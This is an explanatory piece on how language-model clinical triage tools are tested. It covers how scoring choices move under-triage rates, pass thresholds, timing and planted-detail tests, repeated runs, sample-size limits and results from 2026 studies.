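*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* investigates whether the format changes how a model reads the case or how it picks an answer. The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, small models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity whether emergency care was acceptable for the case.

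When the classifier used activity from the patient's story, it ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time in both formats (chance is 50%). When it used activity from just before a forced-letter answer, that figure fell to 87% for the smaller Gemma, 84% for the larger one and 53% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear where the model selects its answer.

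This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The models process text from left to right, and the instruction to answer with a letter came after the story, so their processing of the story could hardly differ between formats. The information about urgency also faded before free-text answers, to 88%, 80% and 49%, so the fading can't by itself explain why the formats give different results. When the researchers directly altered some of the internal features, at most two of 60 answers changed.

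Requiring the models to answer with a letter lowered the smaller Gemma model's accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised the larger one's from 71.7% to 81.7%. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which triage level, the smaller model's accuracy recovered to 69.8%. Developers who use letters in a test should therefore shuffle them.

### How the same answers give 52% or 5%

A reanalysis can produce an under-triage rate of about 5% for ChatGPT Health without changing any of the answers. All the rates below are calculated from the published counts.

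| Answers counted | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear emergencies, all 16 conditions | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
| The same vignettes, plain version only | 1 of 4 | 25.0% |
| Clear emergencies plus the four textbook ones | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |
| All 60 vignettes, all 16 conditions | 46 of 960 | 4.8% |

The 4.8% error rate is calculated over all cases, including those where under-triage was impossible because the patient could stay at home. Marimuthu and colleagues used one ChatGPT Health answer for each of 78 cases, only 12 of which were clear emergencies. In a set like that, four under-triaged cases would give a rate of 5.1%, even if all four were emergencies and the tool had therefore missed a third of the emergencies.

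Leaving out conditions can also change the rate. Counting only the plain version, which has no added opinion or barrier to care, leaves four answers, so one error moves the rate by 25 percentage points.

The scoring of split labels has an even larger effect. For 24 of the 60 vignettes, the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option in 279 of 384 answers, all of which counted as correct. If all 384 answers are added to those for the clear emergencies, the under-triage rate is 7.8% when both options count as correct and 70.1% when only the emergency department does.

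The share of emergencies that a tool under-triages is the most relevant figure for safety. A report should give it as a count, along with the number of separate scenarios and the rule for handling split labels.

### Pass marks and near misses

Verily's test of its Personal Health Assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, avoids several of these problems. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes how the company generated synthetic cases from a published telephone-triage manual and kept 772 after removing duplicates and two patients under 18. A simulated patient answered any questions the tool asked. Physicians who hadn't seen the tool's output then reviewed each case, and the urgency level most of them chose became the reference label. Ties generally went to the more urgent level.

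The tool met one of the company's preset targets only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below that target, so a good score on a small sample wasn't enough.

| Error | Measured rate | 95% interval | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | 6.9% | 4.6% to 9.8% | Under 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent cases sent to self-care | 18.4% | 14.2% to 23.2% | Under 15% | Failed |
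| Over-triage | 11.0% | 8.0% to 14.7% | Under 30% | Passed |

With 406 urgent cases, the tool could have missed at most 11 (2.7%) and still passed. It missed 28.

Most of those misses were in cases where the physicians disagreed. When all of them agreed that a case was urgent, the tool missed 3 of 312. It missed 25 of the remaining 94 (27%). A company that tested only unanimous cases could have passed the same tool. The simulated patients also came with detailed medical histories, including a recent visit to a doctor, which many real users wouldn't have.

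Scoring can also hide a near miss. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic vignettes based on patient statistics from Nigerian health centers. The models could treat the patient at the center, refer them the same day or refer them immediately. For the 100 patients who needed immediate referral, strict sensitivity counts only immediate referral as correct, while lenient sensitivity also accepts same-day referral.

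| Model, July 2026 | Strict sensitivity | Lenient sensitivity | Mild cases kept at the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 100% | 95.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks perfectly safe by the lenient measure, even though it delayed 77 of 100 emergencies. The strict measure does not count unnecessary immediate referrals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% on it partly by being cautious, and also immediately referred 51 of the 60 patients who could have gone later that day.

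Gabriel and Olawuyi also weighted the errors by how serious they were. When missed emergencies counted most, a rule that referred everybody immediately did better than all three models. Every test should include this rule for comparison. The study's labels for types of failure are less reliable than its counts. For example, it describes Llama 3.3 70B as systematically downgrading emergencies, although that model downgraded none.

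Strict scoring can also make a tool look more dangerous than it is. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, which covers 10,030 encounters, one version of a triage tool under-triaged 67.1% of patients at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index. Nearly all of them got level 2, and someone at home needs to go to the hospital at either level. The other version under-triaged 85.1% and put 45.1% at level 3 or a less urgent level, which is much more serious. A test should therefore report how many levels off each error was.

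### Messages that differ only in timing

The tests above provide little evidence about how models handle temporal ambiguity, because their vignettes usually state when the symptoms began. Missing information makes triage harder. In the test by Hua and colleagues, published in August 2026, models instructed to ask for missing details were right in 66.9% of rounds with enough information and 33.5% of rounds without it.

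A developer can test timing by sending the same message repeatedly and changing only the time. The March 10, 2026 message from the woman whose arm went numb is a useful example because her service uses a one-week limit to choose between same-day assessment and a routine appointment.

| Time | Message | Onset in the record | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and recent | "My arm went numb on Sunday. It's fine now." | March 8 | Same-day assessment |
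| Exact and older | "My arm went numb on January 5. It's fine now." | January 5 | Routine appointment |
| Vague | "My arm went numb a while ago. It's fine now." | "A while ago", no earliest date | Ask when |
| Missing | "My arm went numb. It's fine now." | Not stated | Ask when |
| Contradictory | "My arm went numb on Sunday. It's been fine since January." | Both statements | Ask which is right |

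The test needs scripted replies to the tool's questions. If the tool asks when the numbness happened, the reply can be "Sunday" in one run, "January 5" in another and "I don't know" in a third. After "I don't know", the tool should choose same-day assessment. Without scripted replies, testers would have to score an opening question as if it were final advice. Among the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question. They call a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment in this field, including in their own work.

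A model that does well on other measures may still not ask questions. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which rewards models for asking two or three targeted questions before they recommend a level of care, reported triage pass rates from 32% to 88% in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks but only 36% of the triage checks, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% of the triage checks.

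The two exact messages should count as a pair, and the tool should get credit only if it assigns the right level to both. A tool that ignores dates and sends everyone for same-day assessment would get half the messages right but none of the pairs.

The missing-time messages give a direct measure of invention:

Invented-onset rate = missing-time messages for which the record contains an onset ÷ all missing-time messages

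A developer should calculate this before the tool asks any questions, because an onset that appears after the patient answers may be correct. A separate set of pairs should vary how suddenly a symptom began while keeping the date fixed. If both change at once, the test can't show which one the tool used.

### Planted details, absent details and real wording

The same method works for details unrelated to time. To test for unsupported details, the developer lists facts that a message leaves out, such as facial weakness, and counts how often the output states them anyway. To test how the tool handles false information, the developer adds an invented condition to a copy of the message, as Omar and colleagues did, and checks whether the tool bases its advice on that condition.

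Harmless additions to a patient's message are also worth testing, because they can have unexpected effects. In one scenario used by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal lab results. Lab results could also mislead the tool about physical illness. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that all five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the message included the results that proved the diagnosis. In some of those answers, the tool described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring.

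If the test includes other people's opinions, it should score reassuring and alarming opinions separately. A tool may lower the urgency after reassurance and raise it after alarm, and averaging the two scores can hide these shifts.

Test messages also need to sound as if patients wrote them. Developers can have a language model rewrite formal vignettes in everyday language, but this can change the facts. A physician checked the 60 rewrites that Fraile Navarro and colleagues had produced this way and found that eight needed replacing. Four of the eight had softened signs of urgency, and two had weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results. In a timing test, such a change could make a clear case ambiguous without anyone noticing.

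Real patient messages, with identifying details removed, are better for this part of the test because they include misspellings, digressions and vague times that a developer might not think to write. But the true onset is often unknown, so somebody has to ask the patient soon afterwards or label the message "not stated".

### Repeated runs and separate scores

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single run isn't enough to test it. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* defines repeatability by how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and reproducibility by how much they vary when the prompt changes but the patient doesn't. The researchers ran 391 vignettes through GPT-4 ten times with each of nine prompts, producing 35,190 answers. A triage service with one fixed prompt mainly needs to measure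 repeatability, but it should check reproducibility whenever it edits the prompt.

An occasional error can easily go unseen in a few runs. If a tool under-triages a particular emergency in 10% of runs, the chance that the error doesn't appear in any of three runs is 0.9³, or about 73%. The developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That is too many for every message but reasonable for a short list of the most dangerous ones.

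Each run should get separate scores for extraction, triage level and explanation. Comparing the first two helps locate a fault.

| | Level right | Level wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Onset right | The tool worked | The fault is probably in the rule or the choice of level |
| Onset wrong | The onset didn't matter, or two errors canceled out | The wrong onset may have caused the error |

The developer can test whether the wrong onset caused the wrong triage level by correcting the onset by hand and rerunning only the step that chooses the level. If the level is now right, the extraction step needs fixing.

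The explanation needs its own score because a tool can assign the right triage level and still invent details. If the tool also displays its confidence, the test should compare its confidence in right and wrong answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 under-triaged emergencies, all rated with high confidence. The chatbots expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so the confidence score could hardly have warned anyone of these errors. By contrast, *ELICITED* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made severe under-triage errors. Developers therefore have to test confidence again for each model.

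### How many emergencies a test needs

A tool that makes no errors in a small test may still be unsafe. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent emergencies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

For 60 emergencies without a miss, the limit is 4.9%. For 300, it is 1.0%. Misses raise the limit considerably.

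| Emergencies tested | Upper limit with no misses | With one miss | With three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 34% | 53% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

These are one-sided 95% limits. Verily's rule was stricter because it used the upper end of a two-sided interval. Under that rule, the limits with no misses would be about 6.0% for 60 emergencies and 1.2% for 300.

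The calculation assumes that the emergencies are independent. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack are not, because a tool that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. A standard formula adjusts for this:

Effective number of cases = answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of answers per vignette, and *ρ* measures how similar those answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the ChatGPT Health test, *m* is 16 and the published counts give a *ρ* of about 0.6. The 64 emergency answers therefore provide about as much information as 64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.6), or roughly six, independent cases. Even six is an overestimate, because the four vignettes come from two scenarios.

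Repeated runs show how stable the tool is on a given case, but testing how it handles other emergencies requires new cases. A developer with time to check 300 answers will usually learn more about the miss rate from 300 different emergencies than from 30 emergencies run ten times each.

The same arithmetic applies to invented onsets. If a tool leaves the onset blank for all 60 different messages that don't say when symptoms began, it could still invent an onset in nearly 5% of such messages.

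### Results from the second half of 2026

Several studies have tested newer models on emergencies in a single specialty. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 50 vignettes in Chinese, three times each. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues, 2026) used 20 vignettes about the side effects of cancer treatment. In all three studies, the models answered in free text and physicians classified the advice.

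| Date of test | Model | Urgent cases | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |
| August 15, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, AQ | 25, three runs each | 0% for each |
| August 15, 2026 | Kimi 3.0 | 25, three runs each | 1.3% |
| August 15, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 25, three runs each | 6.7% |
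| September 29, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini Flash 3.6, OpenEvidence | 12 | 0% for each |

Readers can't use the table to rank models across dates because the cases differ so much. Sudden, severe testicular pain is an obvious reason to go to the hospital, whereas breathlessness can be routine or fatal. The perfect scores also come from small samples. Zero misses in 12 emergencies is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%, and zero misses in 25 is compatible with a rate of up to 11%.

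Repeated runs reveal inconsistencies that an average hides. Claude Opus 4.8 under-triaged 5 of its 75 emergency answers. These errors involved 3 of the 25 emergency vignettes, each run three times, so at least two vignettes were under-triaged in some runs but not others. The model gave the same triage level in all three runs for 78% of the 50 vignettes, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Xiao and colleagues tested, consistency between two rounds ranged from 84.7% for Grok 4.1 to 94.0% for ChatGPT-5.5.

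A correct triage level didn't guarantee safe advice either. Cai and colleagues found dangerous errors, such as unsafe instructions for self-treatment, in 28 of the 900 answers, while the models under-triaged an emergency in six.

All three groups used the chatbots' public websites, where a company can change the model behind a name without telling users. A test report should therefore give the model's name and the exact date of the test, and a service should repeat its test after every update.

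There is much less evidence from real use. According to Jagga and colleagues, nurses at Noora Health answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month using its triage system, and missed emergencies haven't increased since the new version went live. This is encouraging because the messages come from real families. But the lack of an increase doesn't show what share of emergencies are missed, and a service will rarely hear about an emergency that neither the system nor a nurse recognized.

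A service can look for such cases by calling a random sample of the people it advised to stay at home. If it reaches 300 of them a week later and none needed urgent care for the symptoms they had reported, the true share who need it is probably below about 1%. The service should also ask when the symptoms began and compare the answers with the onsets it stored. Some people may not answer because they are in the hospital, so the service should find out in another way what happened to those it can't reach.
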